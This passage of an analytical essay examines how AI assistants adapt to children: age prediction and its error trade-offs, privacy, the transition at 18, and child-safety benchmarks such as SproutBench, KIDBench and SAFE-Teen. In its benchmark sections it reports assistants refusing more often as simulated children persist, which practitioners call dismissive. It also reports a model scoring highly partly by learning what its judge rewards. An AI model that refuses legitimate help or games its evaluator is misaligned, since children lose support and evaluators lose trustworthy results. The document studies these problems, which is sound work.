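The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because 63 of the 75 people on whom at least two raters agreed were at stage 3, at stage 4 or between them. Someone who labelled everybody "between 3 and 4" without reading anything would be within half a stage for 84% of those people. The model did agree with the raters more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.49 when near misses get partial credit. That may be enough to compare groups, but it is too low to decide how to treat an individual user.

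Inferring stage from ordinary conversation worked far worse. Participants also asked the chatbots they normally used to rate them from their chat history, and 69 people had both a chatbot rating and a human rating. The chatbots' ratings averaged 4.15 and the human raters' averaged 3.67. Kappa was only 0.02, and 41% of the ratings differed by at least a full stage. Xiao and colleagues conclude that stage inference from unstructured chat is not yet reliable and recommend a structured questionnaire if a system adapts at all.

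The study's participants were all adults. Kegan thought that adolescents typically move from stage 2 to stage 3, but the raters placed only three people between those stages and never agreed that anyone was at stage 2. The study therefore tested the models mainly on distinctions that matter less for the girl in the quarrel.

The length of an answer may also have affected its label. In a third experiment, 29 language models filled in the questionnaire. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, answered with single words such as "Disappointed" and was rated at stage 2, while most current large models were rated at stage 4 or slightly higher. A tired sixteen-year-old who types "idk" might likewise be rated at a lower stage than she would be when rested.

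### Doubts about stages

Even a perfect classifier would depend on the theory behind its labels. Stage theories usually hold that a person's thinking has one overall structure at a time and that these structures come in a fixed order. Research on Jean Piaget's theory gave psychologists reason to doubt that thinking has a single structure. Piaget found that when an adult spreads out a row of counters, young children often say that there are now more of them. In 1974 James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson had a teddy bear disturb the row, apparently by accident. Many more children aged four to six then said correctly that the number had stayed the same, so their apparent stage depended on who had moved the counters.

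Robert Siegler later found that children often use several strategies for the same kind of problem and gradually come to rely on the better ones. Xiao and colleagues saw similar unevenness in real adults, whose answers pointed to different stages from one sentence to the next. The answers of the people they invented pointed to the same stage almost throughout.

Kegan's own theory is also hard to test on large samples because its standard measure is a 60-to-90-minute interview that a certified coder has to score. Xiao and colleagues accept that his framework is only one way to describe development and that their questionnaire reflects Western research on adults.

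Gilligan's objection to Kohlberg's scale could also be made to Kegan's stages, which place judging relationships by one's own principles above being shaped by relationships. A girl from a family that prizes duty to parents may be assigned a lower stage for an answer her family considers mature. A defender of Kegan could reply that he was describing how complex people's thinking is, and that people at later stages aren't better people. But a company that gives more freedom to users at later stages is treating the stages as a ranking.

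Age is also an imperfect basis for adapting an assistant. UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel on report calling for guardrails* quotes the American Psychological Association's warning that age is "not a foolproof marker for maturity or psychological competence". A company can reduce the problem with sensible age bands and explanations that users can adjust. Replacing age with an inferred stage would make the problem worse, because a sixteen-year-old can show her age but not her stage of development.

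### How age prediction works

Some users give false birth dates, so a company that uses age bands can use age prediction to estimate from an account whether the user is a minor. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals including general topics of conversation, the times of day when someone uses the account and how long the account has existed. If the estimate changes, a user may move from the adult version to the teen version. An adult can reverse this by verifying their age.

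OpenAI admits that the system is "not perfect" without giving an error rate. The one published figure comes from *The Wall Street Journal*. According to Sherwood News's summary, the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder adds that about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. If the rate applied to all of them, the system would miss about 12 million. The figure isn't official, and OpenAI may have changed the system since. The reports also don't include the rate at which it mistakes adults for minors, although TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* confirms that it has put some adults in teen mode.

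An invented example shows why both rates matter. Suppose minors hold 10,000 of 100,000 accounts, and the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the 90,000 adults. It finds 9,000 minors, misses 1,000 and restricts 4,500 adults, so adults hold a third of the 13,500 flagged accounts.

The company can make the system more or less cautious, but it can't normally reduce both errors just by moving the threshold. The rates in this table are invented too:

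| Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults' share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 3,000 | 900 | 11% |
| 90% | 5% | 1,000 | 4,500 | 33% |
| 97% | 15% | 300 | 13,500 | 58% |

Going from the middle row to the last protects 700 more minors and restricts 9,000 more adults, or about 13 adults for each minor. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the restriction. If $H$ is the harm of treating a minor as an adult and $C$ is the cost of treating an adult as a minor, the company should apply a protection when the probability that the user is a minor exceeds

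$$\frac{C}{C+H}$$

If missing a minor is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the threshold is 10%. A reminder to take a break barely inconveniences an adult, so it could have a low threshold, but a demand for a passport should have a much higher one. The company needs to make these value judgments openly, since the formula only works once someone has chosen $C$ and $H$.

In August and September 2026, after the teen mode launched, Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's system using accounts registered as belonging to adults. Over a week, testers sent 982 prompts, in which they mentioned middle school, puberty and homework, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved the accounts to teen mode.

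This shows a real failure, but it doesn't give an error rate, because the system classifies accounts and the 982 prompts aren't independent tests. Test accounts may also lack the long history on which the system relies, but so does the account of a thirteen-year-old who joined yesterday. An assistant that reads "I'm 13" should apply teen protections to that conversation immediately, even if the company waits for more evidence before changing the account. Some adults will have been joking or asking on a child's behalf, but a temporary restriction won't inconvenience them much.

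### Privacy and disabled users

To find minors, a company also has to examine adults' accounts. An adult can avoid further age predictions by verifying their age, but OpenAI does this through a company called Persona, which may ask for a live selfie, an identity document or both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate.

Anthropic likewise says it receives only a pass or fail from Yoti. But according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, its general privacy policy lets it collect identity documents, photographs and facial measurements when someone verifies their age or identity. A user who reads both may struggle to tell which applies to her selfie.

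A stage label would be more intrusive than either kind of age check. "Under 18" records only that a girl is a minor, and it stops being true on her 18th birthday. "Stage 2" is a judgment about her mind, which could embarrass her if it leaked and might affect how the assistant spoke to her for years. If a company can protect her with the age label, it has no good reason to create the stage label.

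Disabled and neurodivergent people, such as those with autism or attention disorders, are at particular risk of having their age misjudged. To signal that they were young, Common Sense Media's testers mentioned relying on parents for transport and permission. A thirty-year-old with an intellectual disability may also rely on his parents for transport and write in short sentences. If the system takes him for a teenager, he has to submit a selfie or passport to get the treatment other adults receive automatically. Conversely, an autistic twelve-year-old with a formal vocabulary may seem older than she is and lose protections she needs.

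No company appears to have published error rates for disabled users, and a low overall error rate could hide a high one for this group. In the example with 90,000 adults, suppose that 2,000 have an intellectual disability and the system flags 20% of them, or 400. The other 4,100 flagged adults come from the remaining 88,000, a rate of 4.7%. The overall rate is still 5%, but an adult with an intellectual disability is more than four times as likely to face restrictions. Companies should test for this by recruiting disabled adults and minors, with their consent, instead of guessing users' diagnoses from their chats.

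Simpler explanations can still help many disabled people, but anyone should be able to choose them without giving a reason. Choosing them shouldn't reduce an adult's privacy or freedom. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled adults have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, so an assistant shouldn't treat an adult as a child because they prefer simple language.

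### The change at 18

Age bands create a sudden change at their upper limit. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that the company switches off teen protections by default, after notifying the user about a week ahead and sending a reminder around the date. Any link to a parent's account ends, so the parent can no longer manage settings or receive safety alerts. The user can switch a filter for sensitive content back on, but this doesn't restore all the earlier protections. She can also accept a new link with her parent or name a trusted contact. OpenAI is still gradually introducing the automatic transition.

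In principle, parental control should end at 18, because an 18-year-old is a legal adult in most countries and her mother shouldn't receive alerts about her without her agreement. But psychosocial maturity keeps rising after 18 in many countries, and someone who has been confiding in an assistant about an eating disorder may still be ill when she turns 18. If her mother's alerts were her main safeguard, a week may be too short to arrange another.

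A better transition would start at 17. The assistant could show the user each protection, explain which ones will end at 18, and ask which she wants to keep. Rules that don't give anyone else power over her, such as break reminders or homework hints, could stay on until she turns them off. Alerts to her mother would end at 18 unless she chose to continue them. She would also get more say before she turned 18, so that less changed at once.

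The company also has to switch users to the adult version at the right time. OpenAI tells teenagers who receive the notice too early to verify that they are under 18, and parents can't do this for them. A sixteen-year-old who wants the adult version can therefore lose the teen protections by not responding. If a linked parent disputes the change, the company should keep the protections in place until it has checked the teenager's age.

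## Testing whether the assistant suits the children it serves

A company can publish careful rules for each age and still release an assistant that breaks them, because language models don't follow instructions reliably. To find out how a model behaves with children, researchers usually use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of messages or situations that they try on many models and score the same way. Since 2025, several teams have built benchmarks focused on minors.

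### Three benchmarks

*SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 models with 1,283 messages for ages 0–6, 7–12 and 13–18. Language models wrote most of the messages. GPT-4 reworded existing test messages for each age group, and experts in child psychology reviewed the new versions. GPT-3.5 wrote the rest to set specifications, such as a curious question about internet pranks from a boy aged 7 to 12, and GPT-4 checked these messages. Another model, Qwen-2.5, scored each reply from 0 to 5 on six qualities, including safety, emotional support and age appropriateness.

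The average score was 4.03 for ages 0–6 and 4.12 for ages 13–18, with no overall figure for the middle group. That gap is tiny compared with the spread between models, whose scores ranged from 3.26 to 4.61. All the models ran on the researchers' own computers, so the results don't cover the finished products that most children use. The figures are also unreliable. Xing and colleagues elsewhere give the number of models as 35, their counts for each kind of message add up to only 1,186, and they write at one point that psychologists scored the replies.

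Two months later, Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, replaced fixed messages with simulated children aged 6–8, 9–11, 12–14 and 15–17. A language model played each child and talked for five turns with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3.1. The team reports 300 conversations in one place and 1,200 in another. GPT-4o scored nine aspects of safety from 0 to 1, and a reply containing a word forbidden for the child's age got zero. "Meet up", for example, counted as dangerous for a six-year-old but not for a sixteen-year-old.

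The assistants averaged 0.715 with the youngest simulated children and 0.797 with those aged 9–11. Murali and colleagues call this a drop of 11.5%, but the difference is about 10% of the higher score. Gemini was an exception and did best with the oldest group.

The third benchmark, KIDBench, covers only ages 7 to 11. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, wrote its 500 questions themselves, based on online posts in which parents, teachers and childcare workers described what children ask. They sent the questions to 13 models in three ways, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the replies from 1 to 5:

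| What the model could tell about the user | Lowest model average | Highest model average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.74 | 3.31 |
| Hints that a child was asking | 3.03 | 4.43 |
| An instruction giving the age as 7–11 | 3.87 | 4.98 |

One sentence about age therefore affected scores more than the choice of model did. But the low scores in the first row are partly due to the benchmark's design, because a model that knows nothing about the user loses marks if it answers "How are babies made?" as it would for an adult. In the last row, the best models score so close to full marks that the benchmark hardly separates them.

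Arif and colleagues also ran 100 longer scenarios in which a model played the child for five turns. The weaker assistants got worse as the child kept asking, mainly because they refused more often and gave less emotional support. Telling them the child's age raised their scores but did not significantly slow the decline.

The team then trained two models. KIDGuardLlama imitates the judge and gave exactly the same score in 80% of cases. KIDLlama writes replies and was trained on about 22,000 examples that the judge had given full marks. It scored 4.92 even when nothing suggested that the user was a child, compared with 2.81 for the model it was built from. It seems to answer everybody as if they were about nine, which suits a children's app but not an assistant shared by the whole family.

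### Adults and models in the child's part

None of the three teams tested an assistant with real children. They had good reason not to, because nobody should send a distressed seven-year-old to an untested chatbot. But this means the results depend on how well adults and models imitate children.

Test messages that imitate children are least realistic for the youngest. Most children under six can't type, so an adult or a model has to make up what they might say in a written message labelled "0–6". Rewording a message can also remove the danger it was meant to test. In one example from SproutBench, "Describe a fun prank" became "Tell me about a silly joke kids can play at school", which hardly any model would answer badly.

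Murali and colleagues made their younger characters less predictable by raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. They cite Piaget on the variability of young children's behaviour. But the mistakes Piaget found, such as those about the row of counters, follow a pattern and aren't random.

They also compared the characters' language with CHILDES, a collection of transcribed children's speech. The average utterance of a simulated six-to-eight-year-old was 4.2 units long, against 4.1 for real children. They claim only that their characters are plausible, and utterance length can't show what a real child would confide or how she would react to advice. Some of the published samples don't put the character in the child's position. In one that opens with a request for help with fractions, the simulated adolescent answers as the helper, complaining that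 "ur asking for help with fractions". The characters' instructions also tell them to trust everything the assistant says, although half of American teens say they distrust advice from AI companions.

In KIDBench, three annotators rated 70% of a sample of the simulated child's questions as clearly childlike and 26% as having minor problems. The simulated child's hidden goals are less convincing. In a scenario about parents who fight, it tries to get the assistant to play down the violence or advise against telling outsiders. A frightened nine-year-old might do that, but she might also just want to know whether the fighting is her fault.

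Practitioners who work with children have criticised such tests. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 of them, including social workers and therapists, about chatbot replies to 12 invented situations. The researchers argue that model-written prompts often sound like adults, and that benchmarks should not treat refusal as a safe answer. One participant called refusal dismissive, and another said it could confirm a lonely child's belief that asking for help is pointless.

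Some benchmarks are closer to real use. *MinorBench* (2025) bases its risk categories on how pupils at a middle school used and misused a chatbot, though it tests only whether models refuse. KORA, a public child-safety benchmark covering ages 10–12 and 13–17, tests consumer apps through their user interfaces, so its results include the effects of any filters a company has added. But one model plays the child and another scores the conversation, and KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use* acknowledges that nobody can be sure the simulated child talks like a real one.

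Researchers can recruit real children without putting them at risk. They could ask a ten-year-old to read a simulated child's messages and say which ones no child would write. They could also have an adult check finished replies about a quarrel, then show the replies to children and ask what they would do next after reading each one.

### Model judges and old theories

| Benchmark | Human check of the prompts | Human check of the scores | Check with children |
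|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | Experts reviewed the reworded messages | Three child psychologists scored a subset | None |
| Murali and colleagues | Raters could tell the simulated age groups apart | None reported | Recorded speech only, not conversations with AI |
| Arif and colleagues | A child psychologist and a reviewer trained in psychology assessed them | None directly; adults compared some replies | None |

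Qwen-2.5's agreement with the psychologists was good, at 0.78 after correction for chance, but the size of the subset isn't given. Arif and colleagues compared seven models with one another and chose DeepSeek-V4-Pro as their judge because it agreed moderately well with the rest, gave usable output and was cheap. If all seven shared a mistaken idea of what helps a nine-year-old, this comparison would not reveal it.

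The judge also selected KIDLlama's training examples, so KIDLlama's high score is partly a result of learning to write replies that the judge rates highly. Better evidence comes from three adults who compared the models independently of the judge: one parent, one person expecting a child and one with no children. They compared KIDLlama's replies to 90 questions with those of Qwen-3.6-27B, the strongest model in the main test, and each preferred KIDLlama's reply for 53 to 56 of the questions. The study doesn't show which reply a nine-year-old would prefer.

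KIDBench's scoring rubric cites Piaget for its standard of age-appropriate language, and Lawrence Kohlberg and Albert Bandura for moral guidance. For emotional support and boundaries, it cites Lev Vygotsky, who studied how children learn from more capable people. These theories can suggest what to look for in a reply, but they don't specify whether it deserves a 3 or a 4, or whether a higher-scoring reply will be better for the child. Kohlberg's and Piaget's stages have also drawn serious objections, so citing them doesn't settle what a good reply is. Using one standard for everyone from 7 to 11 also hides the large differences within that range.

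The weights given to different qualities can create a difference between ages. Murali and colleagues count emotional safety for 25% of the score at ages 6–8 and 5% at 15–17, and resistance to manipulation for 5% at 6–8 and 25% at 15–17. If the four assistants behaved identically with every age group and got their overall average for each quality, the weights alone would give them 0.756 at 6–8, 0.763 at 9–11 and 0.732 at 15–17. The weights therefore explain very little of the drop with the youngest, but they would make the assistants look worse with older adolescents even if their behaviour were the same.

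### Safety is not the same as fidelity

A model could get full marks on all three benchmarks and still not do what children want. The benchmarks score such things as safety, tone, boundaries and teaching, but none compares a reply with what children of the relevant age said an assistant should do. Common Sense Media's *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter* describes the question of who should set the standard as one the field has not resolved.

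Adults currently set the standard for judging whether an assistant suits children, and that standard includes adults' values. KORA's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* links safer behaviour to "deferring to adults". That is sensible when a ten-year-old asks about taking medicine, but when a sixteen-year-old has fallen out with a friend, it assumes one answer to the disputed question of who should decide.

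*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, used 106 scenarios by clinicians to run 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots. It copied each conversation at a certain point and changed only the teenager's next reply. For example, she accepted outside help in one copy and declined it in the other. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria, or 24.9% when given an instruction, based on OpenAI's rules for teenagers, that stated the user's age and how to protect her. The instruction greatly reduced encouragement of emotional dependence but not failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk, which stayed at 52%.

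Mock and colleagues also read the reasoning that some chatbots write before they reply. When a chatbot noticed a risk but chose to skip or delay a step the clinicians wanted, it was nearly always because the teenager had refused. One chatbot wrote, "User explicitly said they don't want to tell anyone". The judge failed 68% of the replies that followed such reasoning.

The clinicians' standard is right for self-harm, because a girl's refusal doesn't remove the danger. But in an ordinary quarrel, an assistant that stops mentioning her mother after she says no respects a choice that is hers to make. If testers applied the same standard to quarrels, they would train assistants to keep pressing children who have already said no.

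The judge in this study was another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of ratings, but most of those ratings only covered whether a criterion applied. On the 58 ratings of reply quality, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Clinicians checked whether the simulated teenagers sounded real, but no adolescents did.

Adult standards can also miss things that matter to a child's safety. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) examined 174 categories of harm in 17 safety systems and benchmarks, including SproutBench and KORA. It found that 104 of them describe what a model must not write, and that none covers a child who mentions that somebody else is hurting her.

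They then sent five invented messages to six consumer chatbots. In one, a child mentioned violence at home while asking for help with homework. None of the 30 replies included an open question of the kind trained interviewers use, such as "Tell me more about that". One message of each type is too few to give a failure rate, but the result suggests adding a similar message to a test about quarrels, such as one in which a girl complaining about her friend mentions in passing that she is afraid to go home.

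### A test of fidelity to children's values

To find out whether an assistant follows what children value, researchers need children's own judgements about particular scenarios, gathered with picture stories or written cases. They should hold some of these judgements back for testing. If a company writes the assistant's rules from all the judgements and then tests the assistant on the same ones, a good result may only show that the company copied them correctly.

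Suppose 400 children at each of ages seven, twelve and sixteen judge a dozen scenarios. An outside organisation could withhold from the company the answers of 100 randomly chosen children in each age group, along with everyone's answers to three of the scenarios. The first set of answers would show whether the rules fit children who didn't help to write them, and the second would show whether the rules work in new situations.

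The organisation then puts each scenario to the assistant many times in slightly different words. People sort the replies into the options the children were given, such as telling the parent or just listening. Some new children should also sort a sample, because an offer to "involve someone you trust" may sound to a seven-year-old like a threat to tell her mother.

If $p_k$ is the share of children who choose option $k$, and $q_k$ is the share of the assistant's replies that fall under it, the chance that a random reply matches a random child is

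$$M=\sum_k p_k\,q_k$$

The numbers below are invented, for a case about an ordinary quarrel. Whatever the girl's age, the assistant offers to help her tell her parent in 80% of its replies and just listens in the other 20%.

| Age | Tell the parent | Ask the girl first | Help her tell | Just listen | Match with the assistant | Highest possible match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30% | 35% | 25% | 10% | 22% | 35% |
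| 12 | 0% | 15% | 55% | 30% | 50% | 55% |
| 16 | 2% | 8% | 30% | 60% | 36% | 60% |

For the twelve-year-olds, the match is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 50%. Because children disagree with each other, even an assistant that always gave the most popular reply would match only 55%. The 50% match is 91% of that rate. As with parents' predictions, a raw agreement rate means little until researchers compare it with what a simple guess would achieve.

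The organisation should put the same scenarios to parents and experts, and report all the results together. These figures, also invented, show the match as a share of the highest possible for each group:

| Age | Children | Parents | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 63% | 35% | 82% |
| 12 | 91% | 83% | 81% |
| 16 | 60% | 86% | 90% |

An average across ages would hide the problem at sixteen, where the assistant does what adults want rather than what most adolescents want. A safety benchmark would probably miss it too, since offering to help a girl talk to her parent is safe. At seven, the low figure for parents matters more, because a parent of a child that age may reasonably choose to hear about quarrels.

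The assistant's behavior shouldn't always match what children say they want. If many sixteen-year-olds wanted it to keep quiet about a friend who was threatening to kill herself, it should still get help. Testers should therefore report results on personal questions separately from results on questions of danger, and treat children's answers as the standard only for the personal questions.

An assistant can also get the best score by giving every twelve-year-old the reply the majority prefers, which would disappoint the other 45%. The test therefore needs a second part that uses the branching method from SAFE-Teen. In one copy of the conversation, the girl says she only wants to talk, and in another she asks for help telling her mother. A good assistant does what she asks in both. A third copy could add that the friend has been hitting her. If children's support for telling an adult rises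 by 50 points and the assistant's replies stay the same, it has missed the distinction children make between private business and danger.

This test has limits. With 100 children at each age, the margin of error for each share is up to ten percentage points. The children are also answering about a girl in a story rather than a quarrel of their own. Watching which finished reply a child likes best wouldn't solve this, because people tend to like flattery. It would be better to ask the child again after a real quarrel, if the child and their parent agree.

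### What only follow-up can show

Some effects appear too slowly for any test of replies to detect. A twelve-year-old who gets good advice from an assistant about every quarrel for a year may end up less able to handle one without it, or she may learn from it how to apologise and need it less. Each conversation could look the same in both cases. KORA says its short conversations miss bonds that build over weeks, and Mock and colleagues say theirs don't capture long-term use.

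Researchers can learn about such changes by following the same minors over time. In a study published in 2024, Shunsen Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. The share they classed as dependent on AI rose from 17% to 24%. Adolescents with more emotional problems in the first survey were more likely to be dependent by the second, but dependence in the first survey did not predict more emotional problems later. This makes it less likely, but not impossible, that AI had caused the problems. Nobody assigned the adolescents to use AI, so something else, such as trouble at home, could have led to both the dependence and the emotional problems. Harm from AI might also take longer to appear than the study lasted.

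Random assignment gives much stronger evidence about causes. The Turkish maths experiment, published in 2025, assigned classes at random to different versions of a chatbot, so its results show that the ordinary version lowered exam scores. But it covered only a few sessions of maths practice and can't show what happens to friendships over a year. A four-week study of loneliness by OpenAI and MIT, also from 2025, included only adults.

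To study the quarrel case, researchers could randomly assign 1,000 twelve-year-olds, with their own and their parents' consent, to two versions of an assistant. Both versions would have the same protections against serious danger. One would suggest talking to a parent whenever a girl was upset about a friend, and the other would first ask what kind of help she wanted. Every few months, researchers would repeat a survey of her values and ask about her last quarrel, including whom she turned to, whether she tried to settle it herself and how long the quarrel lasted.

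In an invented example, 40% of each group agree at the start that quarrels with friends are theirs to sort out. A year later, 55% of the first group and 63% of the second agree. Most of the increase probably comes from growing up, since it happened in both groups. The eight-point difference, with a margin of error of about six, is the evidence that the assistant changed their views. The calculation works only if researchers keep in touch with everyone they assigned to either group. If girls who feel watched stop using the first version and drop out, those who remain will make that version look better than it is.

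The same influence could distort the fidelity test. Suppose a company repeats the test every year with its own users and finds that the match rises from 60% to 75%. The assistant may have come to reflect adolescents' values better, or its users may have come to agree with it. To tell the difference, the outside organisation should keep the assistant's first replies and compare them with users' answers each year. If users' answers move towards those replies, and the answers of similar adolescents randomly assigned to another version do not, the assistant has probably influenced its users.
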